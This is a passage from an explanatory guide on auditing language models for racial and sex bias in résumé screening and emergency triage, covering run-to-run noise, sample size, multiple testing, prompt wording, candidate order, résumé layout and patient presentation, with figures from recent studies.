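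Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation but doesn't replace repeat runs. It removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but answers from a model hosted by an outside company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested models that grade other models' answers, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict changed in 13.9% of comparisons at a temperature of 1 and in 7.9% at zero.

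*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) explains that the small variations in a hosted service's arithmetic matter most in long answers, where one changed token can alter everything after it. The study also found that Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through Amazon's cloud service, rejects any temperature setting. If the employer or hospital will run the model at a temperature above zero, the auditor should test it at that temperature, because the model can behave differently at zero.

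Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot shows how easily an audit could mistake this variation for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. The comparison was imperfect because one prompt in the original set had slightly different wording. The researchers now recommend running every version several times, in random order, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect one group's versions more than the other's.

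### Symmetric and lopsided flips

Random variation doesn't systematically favour one group, so it should produce about as many flips in each direction. Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-oss-120b fit this pattern. Its decisions flipped in 11.7% of pairs, twice the rate for GPT-3.5, but 1,382 flips favoured the White-named version and 1,421 the Black-named one, a gap of only 0.16 percentage points. Gemma-4-31B was more stable, flipping in just 2.3% of pairs, but more biased, with 193 flips in one direction and 354 in the other. Gao and colleagues treated temperature zero as fully repeatable and don't report a repeat-run rate, so the share of these flips that is random is unknown. Their test of direction is still valid because random flips would split evenly.

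Symmetry doesn't rule out bias, however. A model that favours women for nursing posts and men for construction jobs could produce an even split overall. The auditor can check for this by calculating the gap separately for each type of job or medical complaint, preferably using categories chosen before seeing the results.

A model may react to any change in the text, so flips can exceed the repeat-run rate even when the group has no effect. To measure this, an auditor can replace one name with another of the same race and sex. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its triage level in 12.0% of Young and Matthews' sex-swapped pairs and in 9.9% of pairs where only the name changed and the sex stayed the same. Most of the 12.0% may therefore reflect sensitivity to names in general.

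*Bias in the Tails* (2026) objects to dismissing such flips as noise. It reports that changing the name on a résumé altered some individual scores even where the average gap between groups vanished, and argues that such arbitrary decisions are unfair whichever way they go. This is a good reason to report the flip rate, but not to call it discrimination against a group.

### How many pairs an audit needs

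The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the share of pairs that the auditor expects to be discordant, ψ. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists, a good approximation is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × ψ / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 6% of pairs are discordant, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs to detect a 2-point gap and about 19,000 to detect a half-point gap. Detecting a gap one-quarter the size requires 16 times as many pairs.

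Instability increases the number of pairs an audit needs. If 20% of pairs are discordant, detecting the same 2-point gap takes about 3,900 pairs. The auditor can estimate ψ from a pilot, but an estimate from a very small pilot can be misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues' repeat-run rate was 13.6% with four cases and 8.7% with 16. Planning from the four-case rate would make the main study more than 50% larger than planning from the 16-case rate.

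Auditors can reduce the noise in two ways. One is to run each version several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this cut Bellibatlu and colleagues' repeat-run rate by 39%, but the audit's result then applies only if the deployed system also uses majority answers. The other is to give both versions the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) does. This works only if the auditor can set the model's seed. The same study reports its repeat-run variation and the smallest effect it could detect, and every audit should report both.

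### Clusters and multiple tests

The sample-size formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, and a model that reacts to names in one pair may do the same in the other three. Such correlated pairs form a cluster and contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 1,200 pairs to about 1,900.

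The auditor can allow for clusters by resampling whole postings. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5 ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Clustering matters most when a study runs a few cases many times. Bellibatlu and colleagues' 8.7% comes from 4,320 comparisons but only 16 patients, so its interval runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. Results can also cluster by name, which is another reason to use many names.

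Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. An audit of 14 unbiased models, each tested independently at the 5% level, has about a 51% chance of wrongly flagging at least one as biased. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for 14 models to 0.36%. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were significant before this correction but not after it.

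Bonferroni is strict, and with dozens of tests it can hide real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results to, say, 5%. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / *m*, and counts every result up to and including that one as a finding. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied it to 36 comparisons of how five models treated names in hiring, lending and triage. In one comparison, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point hiring scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That difference would have counted as a finding on its own, but none of the 36 remained significant after the correction.

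A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is fair, since the study may have been too small to detect a gap. To support a claim of fairness, the auditor has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran set this margin at 0.067 positions in a ranking of four candidates, the size of an effect reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their first hiring results were inconclusive, so they added 12,000 candidate placements and could then rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the margin remained possible.

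### Checking that the test can find bias

An audit may find no bias because its method can't detect it. One way to check is to add a bias of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. For example, an auditor could take a model's real answers, change the answer from yes to no for 2% of the Black-named versions, and calculate the gap again.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings. They estimated the planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and the one of 0.25 at 0.19. Their estimates for the disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals included zero. Their test could therefore detect a large bias but could not reliably detect one of the size under dispute. Planting a bias in the answers checks only the statistics, not whether the model detected the names, so the auditor still has to test the identity cues separately.

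Another control is to check that the model can tell strong candidates from weak ones, because a model that accepts everyone or ignores the résumé has no selection-rate gap. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint from July, used this control on three models before testing them for bias. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". Race and gender effects stayed very small throughout. The models did favour candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The small race and gender effects are better evidence of fairness than they would be if the models had not passed this check.

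The test set should also include unqualified candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that an audit limited to qualified people can only detect a model that scores a group too low. A model that inflated the scores of everyone in one group would pass, even if it advanced unqualified people from that group.

### Better candidates and ties

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the quality check into a measurement. They collected 186 job descriptions and, for each one, had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then created weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger candidates by adding one to three preferred qualifications. A model compared two résumés and could choose either or abstain. It should choose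 the better candidate, or abstain if the two are equally qualified.

The table gives results for six of the nine models, all of them now several releases old. Where there are two figures, they are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column covers software-engineering jobs only.

| Model | Chose the better candidate: one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate: three apart | Abstained on ties |
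|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 98%, 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 73%, 81% | 18% |

Neither score is enough alone. Llama 3.3 70B scored very well on ties, but it also abstained on many unequal pairs, where there was a right answer, and abstentions made up 94% of its errors on those pairs. Llama 3.1 8B instead picked a winner in most ties. On real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points.

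Ties can also reveal bias. When awards or memberships stated the candidates' race and sex, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of ties and each of the other three groups in 22% to 25%. When names were the only cue, the rates ranged from 10% to 12%. Without the option to abstain, most models chose White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Allowing abstention could reverse the result, as it did for software jobs, where the models chose White candidates more often than Black ones. An employer that needs a full ranking should therefore test the model without the option to abstain.

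A model that picks a winner between tied candidates isn't always responding to identity. Castleman and colleagues reworded one résumé in each tied pair so that the two weren't obvious copies, and a model may have preferred the wording. But when Vohra and Ravikiran used otherwise identical applications, their models tied every set, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, so those ties are not evidence about the effect of race.

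Rewording the instructions can also change the results. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their prompt by hand without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on ties rose from 37% to 89%, and its share of correct choices on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%.

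## Testing the wording, format and order of a hiring prompt

Castleman and colleagues changed one model's answers sharply by rephrasing their instructions, so an employer can't assume that a gap between demographic groups measured with one prompt will hold for another. An auditor can check by asking for the same decision with several prompts and calculating the gap for each. The prompts can vary in wording, answer format, order of material or résumé layout.

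### Building a set of prompts

The auditor starts with the prompt that the employer uses or plans to use, then writes variants that ask for the same decision. "Should this candidate advance to a phone screen?" and "Decide whether to offer this candidate a phone screen" are equivalent, but "Is this candidate outstanding?" sets a higher standard. A description of the employer or an instruction to be fair adds new content, so it belongs in a separate test.

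For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) wrote one prompt and had ChatGPT produce reworded versions. This method is quick, but someone still has to check that the rewording hasn't changed the hiring standard. Prompt sets can be large; An, Acquaye and colleagues used 820 templates in a 2024 study in which models accepted or rejected job applicants.

A test has to run every prompt variant on both versions of every résumé. If a stricter wording went mostly to the men's versions, its effect would look like a bias against men. Testing every combination of features quickly increases the number of answers needed. Five wordings, two answer formats and two orders of the job criteria make 20 prompts, which require 40,000 answers for 1,000 matched pairs. Changing one feature at a time takes only seven prompts and 14,000 answers, but it can miss the effects of combinations,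 such as a wording that creates a gap only when the model gives a score.

Suppose four wordings, each tested on 1,000 pairs, produce gaps of 3, 1, 1 and −1 percentage points in favour of men. The average is 1 point, but an employer using the first wording has a gap three times as large, and one using the last has a gap in favour of women. The auditor should therefore report the average, the range and the number of wordings that reverse the gap.

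Some of that spread is sampling error. If 10% of pairs are discordant, each gap has a standard error of √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 point. The four gaps have a standard deviation of 1.63 points, and removing the error gives an estimate of the spread due to wording:

√(1.63² − 1²) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Four wordings are too few for a precise estimate. The calculation also probably understates the effect of wording, because it treats the errors as independent even though all four wordings use the same résumés.

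A sensitivity index measures how far a change of prompt moves the model's answers. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, used the absolute proportion difference (APD), which compares the share of each possible answer *g* under two prompts:

APD = ½ Σ*g* |*P*₁(*g*) − *P*₂(*g*)|

It is 0 when the two prompts produce the same mix of answers and 1 when they have no answers in common. When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", it equals the change in the share of "yes". In this invented example, the last two columns compare each wording with the first.

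| Wording | Women advanced | Men advanced | Gap (women − men) | APD, women | APD, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 58% | +2 points | – | – |
| Second | 40% | 38% | +2 points | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Third | 59% | 61% | −2 points | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The second wording is stricter for everyone and leaves the gap unchanged. The third barely changes the totals but reverses the gap. APD therefore measures prompt sensitivity rather than bias, and the auditor still has to calculate the gap for every wording. APD also misses individual decisions that change in opposite directions, because they cancel out in the totals it compares.

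### The wording of instructions and job advertisements

In *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026) tested hiring decisions and found that every model was sensitive to how they wrote the prompt. The prompt usually includes the job advertisement, and employers write a new one for each vacancy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered language in the job description may affect which sex a model favours.

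Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this idea on six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 20 job advertisements with "agentic" words, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with "communal" words, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. This task is closer to recommending jobs on a job board than to screening applicants.

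Women averaged 7.53 for the communal advertisements and 6.72 for the agentic ones, while men averaged 7.11 and 6.85. Women therefore led by 0.42 points with communal language and trailed by 0.13 with agentic language. That shift of about half a point is the evidence of bias, but the researchers didn't test whether it was statistically significant. They tested each sex separately and found a significant effect only for women, which doesn't show that women and men were affected differently.

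The two sets of advertisements also described different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. The pattern was similar when the models saw the descriptions without the job titles, but those descriptions still came from different jobs. Isolating the effect of wording would require an agentic and a communal advertisement for each job.

The researchers' test of race did use such pairs. For each of 20 jobs, one advertisement promised equal opportunity and welcomed people from under-represented backgrounds, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can serve as code for excluding people by race or class. The table gives the average recommendation across the six models.

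| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" language as penalising non-White candidates, whose scores did fall further than those of White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advertisement, so on average the "cultural fit" language mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had with the inclusive language. Results also differed between models. With the "cultural fit" advertisements, Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

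These advertisements differ in meaning as well as wording. One that welcomes under-represented candidates suggests that race is relevant, so the models may have been responding to its content. The candidate profiles also contained no work history, only a sex or race and a line about exploring new job opportunities, so the demographic label probably had more influence than it would in a full résumé.

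### A yes or no, a score or a choice

Scores can show changes too small to reverse a yes-or-no answer, although many candidates will tie on a short scale. When a model has to choose between two similar candidates, even a slight preference can decide the outcome.

Rozado compared choices with scores. He gave 22 models, none of them current, a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a male first name and one with a female first name. Each model chose the better candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, there were 30,690 usable decisions. The models chose the female-named candidate in 56.9% of them. Every model favoured women, and the preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work.

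When the same models scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, the female-named CVs averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher than the male-named ones. No model showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean a randomly chosen female-named CV outscored a male-named one about 52.5% of the time. Asking the models to choose therefore seems to have strengthened the preference beyond what the separate scores would predict.

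eWeek reports a study by Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi in which mid-sized open models had to choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real Indian job advertisements. The models were more likely to recommend men, especially for better-paid jobs. Rozado found a preference for women, but the two studies used different models, advertisements and prompts, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

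The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model has to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same résumé, a model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the disadvantage in pay.

Where the model's probabilities are available, they can help explain a gap in its decisions. Gao and Kreiss found that prompt changes affected the words a model chose more than the probabilities behind them. Because the probabilities show how close each decision was, an auditor should report them alongside the decisions applicants would face. The auditor should collect both using the answer format that the employer will use.

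### Which candidate comes first

The models Rozado tested also favoured the CV that came first, choosing it in 63.5% of decisions. This preference was significant in 21 of the 22 models. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second CV. Male and female names appeared equally often in each position, so the order doesn't explain the overall preference for women.

Because the design was balanced, the two overall figures are enough to work out how often the models chose each candidate in each position.

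| Candidate's name | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 70% | 43% |
| Male | 57% | 30% |

Order mattered more than gender, since a man listed first beat a woman listed second 57% of the time. An audit would have reported a very strong preference for women if it always listed the woman first, and a bias against women if it always listed her second.

To avoid this error, the auditor can run every pair in both orders and average the results. An employer making real decisions can also run both orders, accept a winner only if the model chooses the same person both times, and otherwise call it a tie. Longer lists have too many orders to try them all. Five candidates can be listed in 120 orders, but rotating the list so that each candidate takes each position once requires only five. Starting from a new random order for each job prevents the same candidates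 from always being neighbours.

Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. This small preference for men disappeared when the study alternated the letters between the sexes, which suggests that the labels caused it.

The CVs in each pair were closely matched, so the models had little else to base a choice on. Order could matter less when one candidate is clearly stronger, but the study didn't test such pairs. A think-tank report from the Manhattan Institute, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, also found that the order of candidates can affect a model's selections.

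The order of the job criteria needs a separate test because a model might give more weight to whatever comes first. If the list opens with "continuous employment", for example, the model might mark down applicants who took time off to raise children, and these are more likely to be women. The auditor can reverse the list, leave everything else unchanged and compare the gaps. Rozado's results concern only the order of the candidates.

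### System message or user message

The deployer also decides whether each fact or instruction goes in the system message or the user message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moving a demographic fact between the two changed a model's decisions. Six commercial models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, which included organ transplants and disaster response. Some prompts identified the user as a member of one of 50 groups, and others gave no identity.

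The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant patients A, C, B, D when the system message described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user message did. Four patients form six pairs, and only B and C changed places, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

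In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system message moved the rankings further from the rankings given when no identity was stated than stating it in the user message did. But the system message also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user message only stated the identity. That instruction alone could explain the larger effect.

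This is weak evidence about hiring because the demographic fact described the person asking for the ranking, not the people being ranked, and none of the scenarios involved recruitment. A direct test would put the same sentence about the candidate in the system message in one run and in the user message in another.

Moving a fact to a different part of the prompt can also complicate other comparisons. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi had their models rate the same advertisements in the role of a job seeker, the effect of agentic language on women almost disappeared. They attribute this to the change of role, but they had also moved the person's sex from the user message to the system message.

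### Changing how a résumé looks

Equally qualified applicants present themselves differently, and software that extracts text from a PDF can scramble the layout. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five résumés for each candidate. One résumé used ordinary bullet points, one was wordier, one was written in paragraphs, one was polished in the style of an AI writing tool, and one contained simulated extraction errors. Software checked that the qualifications stayed the same.

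Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates at a time. Changing the presentation changed which candidate scored higher in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often, with 78.1% correct, but its result still changed in 29.6% of comparisons.

The prompt's format also mattered. A chat template is the set of markers that separates instructions from replies, and each chat model learns its own during training. Adding the correct template raised Llama's accuracy from 62.2% to 78.1% and reduced the share of changed results from 35.7% to 29.6%. It raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 28.7% to 57.6%, but also raised the share of changed results from 36.3% to 45.6%. An audit that leaves out the template may therefore be testing a noticeably different system.

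The measure counts a tie that becomes a win as a change, so not all of these changes are reversals. One in five comparisons was between equally qualified candidates. Chen and Xiao also don't report a repeat-run flip rate, so some of the changes could be random. On the other hand, they always gave both candidates the same style of résumé. In a real pool, a polished résumé may compete with a badly extracted one, which could have a larger effect.

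The study had no identity cues, so it can't show whether this instability contributes to demographic gaps. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on four embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. For each model, they measured how many of the top-ranked résumés dropped out of the top group after a change.

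When the new name suggested a different race or sex, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out, but replacing a name with another from the same group had a very similar effect. Formatting could have an even larger effect. When the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces, 73% of the top five dropped out of the ranking by Mistral's embedding model. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest that some apparent unfairness may come from general brittleness, where almost any small change can alter the ranking.

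The drop-out rate alone can't distinguish demographic bias from general brittleness because, like the flip rate, it doesn't show which group loses. General brittleness should affect both directions about equally. With Mistral's model, changing male names to female ones pushed out 63% of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out only 28%, a difference too large for brittleness alone to explain.

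The other three models had the opposite pattern for sex, dropping more résumés when female names became male. They also dropped more when White names became Black than when Black names became White. The evidence therefore supports both explanations, with much of the movement coming from general brittleness and some from a preference between groups that varies by model. These figures apply to the search stage, where the model receives no instructions. A chat model that reads the whole résumé may behave differently.

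Brittleness can also disadvantage a group even if the model does not react to identity. If applicants from one group more often use a résumé template that the software reads poorly, sensitivity to layout will lower that group's selection rate. An auditor can check for this by comparing the layouts that real applicants from each group submit, then testing those layouts with the names held constant.

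### Prompts that look like bias tests

Audit prompts are often short and artificial, with a stated race or sex and little else. Gao and Kreiss tested whether prompts like these change a model's answers about gender. They gave six open-weight models a description such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured the probability that each model would continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts added an instruction to complete the description, and some also mentioned inferring the person's gender.

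For most models, mentioning gender produced an average APD of about 0.6, so roughly 60% of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the change for "she" varied by model. The researchers also added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the prompts of an existing benchmark. On one set of questions, where zero means no preference, Flan-T5-XL's bias score fell from 0.85 to 0.24, and Flan-T5-Large's reversed direction, from 0.42 to −0.10.

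A model could produce these results without recognising that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss point out that pronoun use may be different in training text about gender bias, and a model could reproduce that pattern.

Their tasks are also very different from hiring. The models had to refer to a person of unknown sex, for whom "they" is a reasonable choice, whereas a screening model judges an applicant's qualifications and is often given the applicant's name. The prompts that mentioned gender sometimes also asked for a pronoun instead of any word. In the published multiple-choice templates, the version that doesn't mention gender offers "He" and "She", while the version that mentions it offers "He" and "They". That difference alone could make "they" more common.

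In Rozado's study, which is a more relevant comparison, adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of female-named candidates chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. This slightly increased the existing preference for female-named candidates, although the names had already made gender fairly clear. To check a particular system, an auditor can run the same matched pairs through a short audit prompt and the employer's full prompt. If the gap appears only with the full prompt, an audit using only the short one would have missed a bias that affects real applicants.

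## Testing how a patient's case is presented to a triage model

A résumé's layout can change a hiring model's decision, and a patient's case can vary in many more ways. An auditor can change the order of the facts, so that the patient mentions crushing chest pain first or only after describing a bad night's sleep. The auditor can also make the writing calm or panicked, or add remarks by other people, such as a husband who says his wife always worries too much. The social details in the notes and the amount of information available so far can be varied too.

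The illness has to stay the same when its presentation changes, which is hard to ensure. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a physician checked 60 medical cases that a language model had rewritten in a patient's voice. Eight rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, four of them by softening signs of urgency.

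A triage model's sensitivity to how cases are presented becomes demographic bias only if presentation affects its urgency ratings more for one group than for another, or if one group's cases are more often presented in a way that lowers those ratings.

### How much of the conversation the model has seen

Most triage tests give the model a finished record, but a nurse learns about the patient bit by bit. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models partway through the encounter. They used software to turn 425 emergency records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations.

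The first four turns cover the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. The model assigns an ESI level after those turns, then again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining conversation. In a conversation of average length, about 20 turns, these checkpoints fall after turns 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Each prompt contains the ESI rules and the conversation so far.

The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using quadratic weighted kappa:

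κ = 1 − (mean squared difference in levels) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score squares the differences, so an error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one level.

| Model | Full record | Software-written: first 4 turns | Software-written: whole conversation | Clinician-written: first 4 turns | Clinician-written: whole conversation |
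|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

No model clearly improved after the chief complaint, and the two Qwen models became significantly worse on the software-written conversations. The clinician-written set is too small to rule out a moderate improvement; Claude's change there was +0.09 (interval −0.06 to +0.24). Extended reasoning was off in these runs, but turning it on did not remove the plateau.

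Three clinicians did far better than the models on 50 of the same software-written conversations, so missing information doesn't explain the models' low scores. At each checkpoint, the clinicians could assign an ESI level or wait for more of the conversation. They tended to wait, and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Given the same choice, most models decided after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, and the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians' scores are unusually high for triage, perhaps because the software worked from records with a known ESI level and wrote clearer cases than nurses usually hear.

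More evidence also made the four open-weight models less confident in the right answer. The typical probability that Qwen 3.5 27B assigned to the correct level fell from about 8% after four turns to about 2% at the end. All six models assigned too many patients to level 2 or 3, and at every checkpoint they undertriaged patients who belonged at level 1.

### Whether the order of facts matters

Srirag and colleagues describe the models as anchored on the chief complaint, meaning they rely too heavily on the first information they receive. To test this, the researchers shuffled the conversation's turns, deleted the first four, or moved those four to the end.

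Shuffling the turns lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by 0.09 to 0.25, but it also changed which facts the model had seen by then, so order alone may not explain the drop. The last checkpoint is a better test of order because the model has seen all the same turns by then, only in a different sequence. Agreement there changed by no more than 0.03 for any model on the software-written conversations, and none of the changes was statistically clear. Moving the chief complaint to the end made no clear difference either.

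The content of the complaint therefore seems to matter more than its position. When the first four turns were deleted, only three of the six models scored clearly lower at the end, probably because later turns repeated or implied the complaint. "Anchoring" may be the wrong word for what is mainly a failure to use later evidence. Kappa could also miss changes for individual patients that cancel out, so an auditor should also report how many triage levels change.

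The study did not compare demographic groups. A gap between groups could arise if one group more often mentions the most alarming symptom late, since a model that gains little from later turns might miss it. To check, an auditor could run matched pairs through all five checkpoints, calculate the gap at each, and record when the key symptom comes up in real conversations with each group.

### Social details in the notes

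Zhang tested 32 social and practical details that should not determine a patient's urgency, such as insurance, neighbourhood and time of arrival. Some came from earlier research and ChatGPT suggested the rest. Each had two versions, which ChatGPT drafted and Zhang edited. The "positive" version described a patient who might seem less urgent, and the "negative" version one who might seem more urgent. Zhang put one of these sentences at the start of each of 220 emergency cases and compared the triage level GPT-4o-mini assigned with the level it assigned to the same case without the sentence.

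The positive and negative versions moved the level in opposite directions for some details and in the same direction for others, while a few details had little effect. The two versions produced significantly different levels for about 24 of the 32 details, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

Zhang attributes the shifts in the same direction to the model reacting to certain words without understanding them. The model might also react to any added sentence, so the test needs a control sentence of similar length with no social content.

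Many of the opposite shifts could be medically reasonable. Zhang removed some clinical information from the drafts, but several pairs still contained details that a nurse might properly consider.

| Detail | Positive version | Negative version | Possible clinical relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Arrived within 10 minutes of first symptoms | Lives over an hour away and had travel delays | Time since onset affects treatment for stroke |
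| Recent hospital stay | None in the past year | Discharged within the past two weeks | The symptoms may be a complication |
| Health literacy | Understands medical information | Has trouble with instructions and asks for repetition | Could be new confusion, a sign of level 2 |
| Domestic safety | Feels safe at home | Fears a partner after recent conflict | Possible injury or continuing danger |
| Insurance | Comprehensive private cover | Uninsured and delayed care because of cost | The delay may matter, but the insurance doesn't |
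| Neighbourhood income | High | Low | None for urgency |

The neighbourhood pair is the strongest test of bias in this table because it has no obvious clinical meaning. Rewriting the insurance pair as "has private insurance" and "has no insurance" would remove the delay and make it nearly as good a test.

The transport pair has a similar flaw. One patient recognised the symptoms promptly and came by private car, while the other struggled to find transport and came by ambulance. The model may have reacted to the delay rather than the ambulance, which weakens Zhang's argument that the model's response to ambulances favours White patients. Zhang also reports the shift averaged across all patients, so the results don't show whether the same sentence has a larger effect for one race or sex.

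### How patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the writing in 208 patient messages, made up of 61 invented questions from cancer patients and 147 Reddit posts. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource. These models are now several generations old.

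Some edits added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", or dramatic phrases such as "oh god". Others added typos to 3% of the characters, inserted extra spaces, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. The researchers ran each message several times and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, in advice about managing at home. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically clear.

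| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0* | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last two columns include only changes towards less care. Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that many other answers changed towards more care. The table therefore shows that the advice was unstable, but not that an emotional patient would receive less care on balance.

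*The Medium is the Message* also compared the effects of the edits for male and female patients. After most edits, the models were more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including for women who needed one. When extra spaces were added, errors were about 7% more common for women. This is direct evidence that the effect of presentation differs by sex, but it has two weaknesses.

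The men and women had written about different illnesses, so the women's cases may have been more borderline. Making male and female versions of every message and applying each edit to both would have been better. The edits may also have been faulty. The published example of extra spaces comes from a female patient's message but contains the stray word "male" twice, and the gender-removed version of the same case still lists the patient as male. If these errors were also in the test data, contradictory information about the patient's sex could explain some of the differences.

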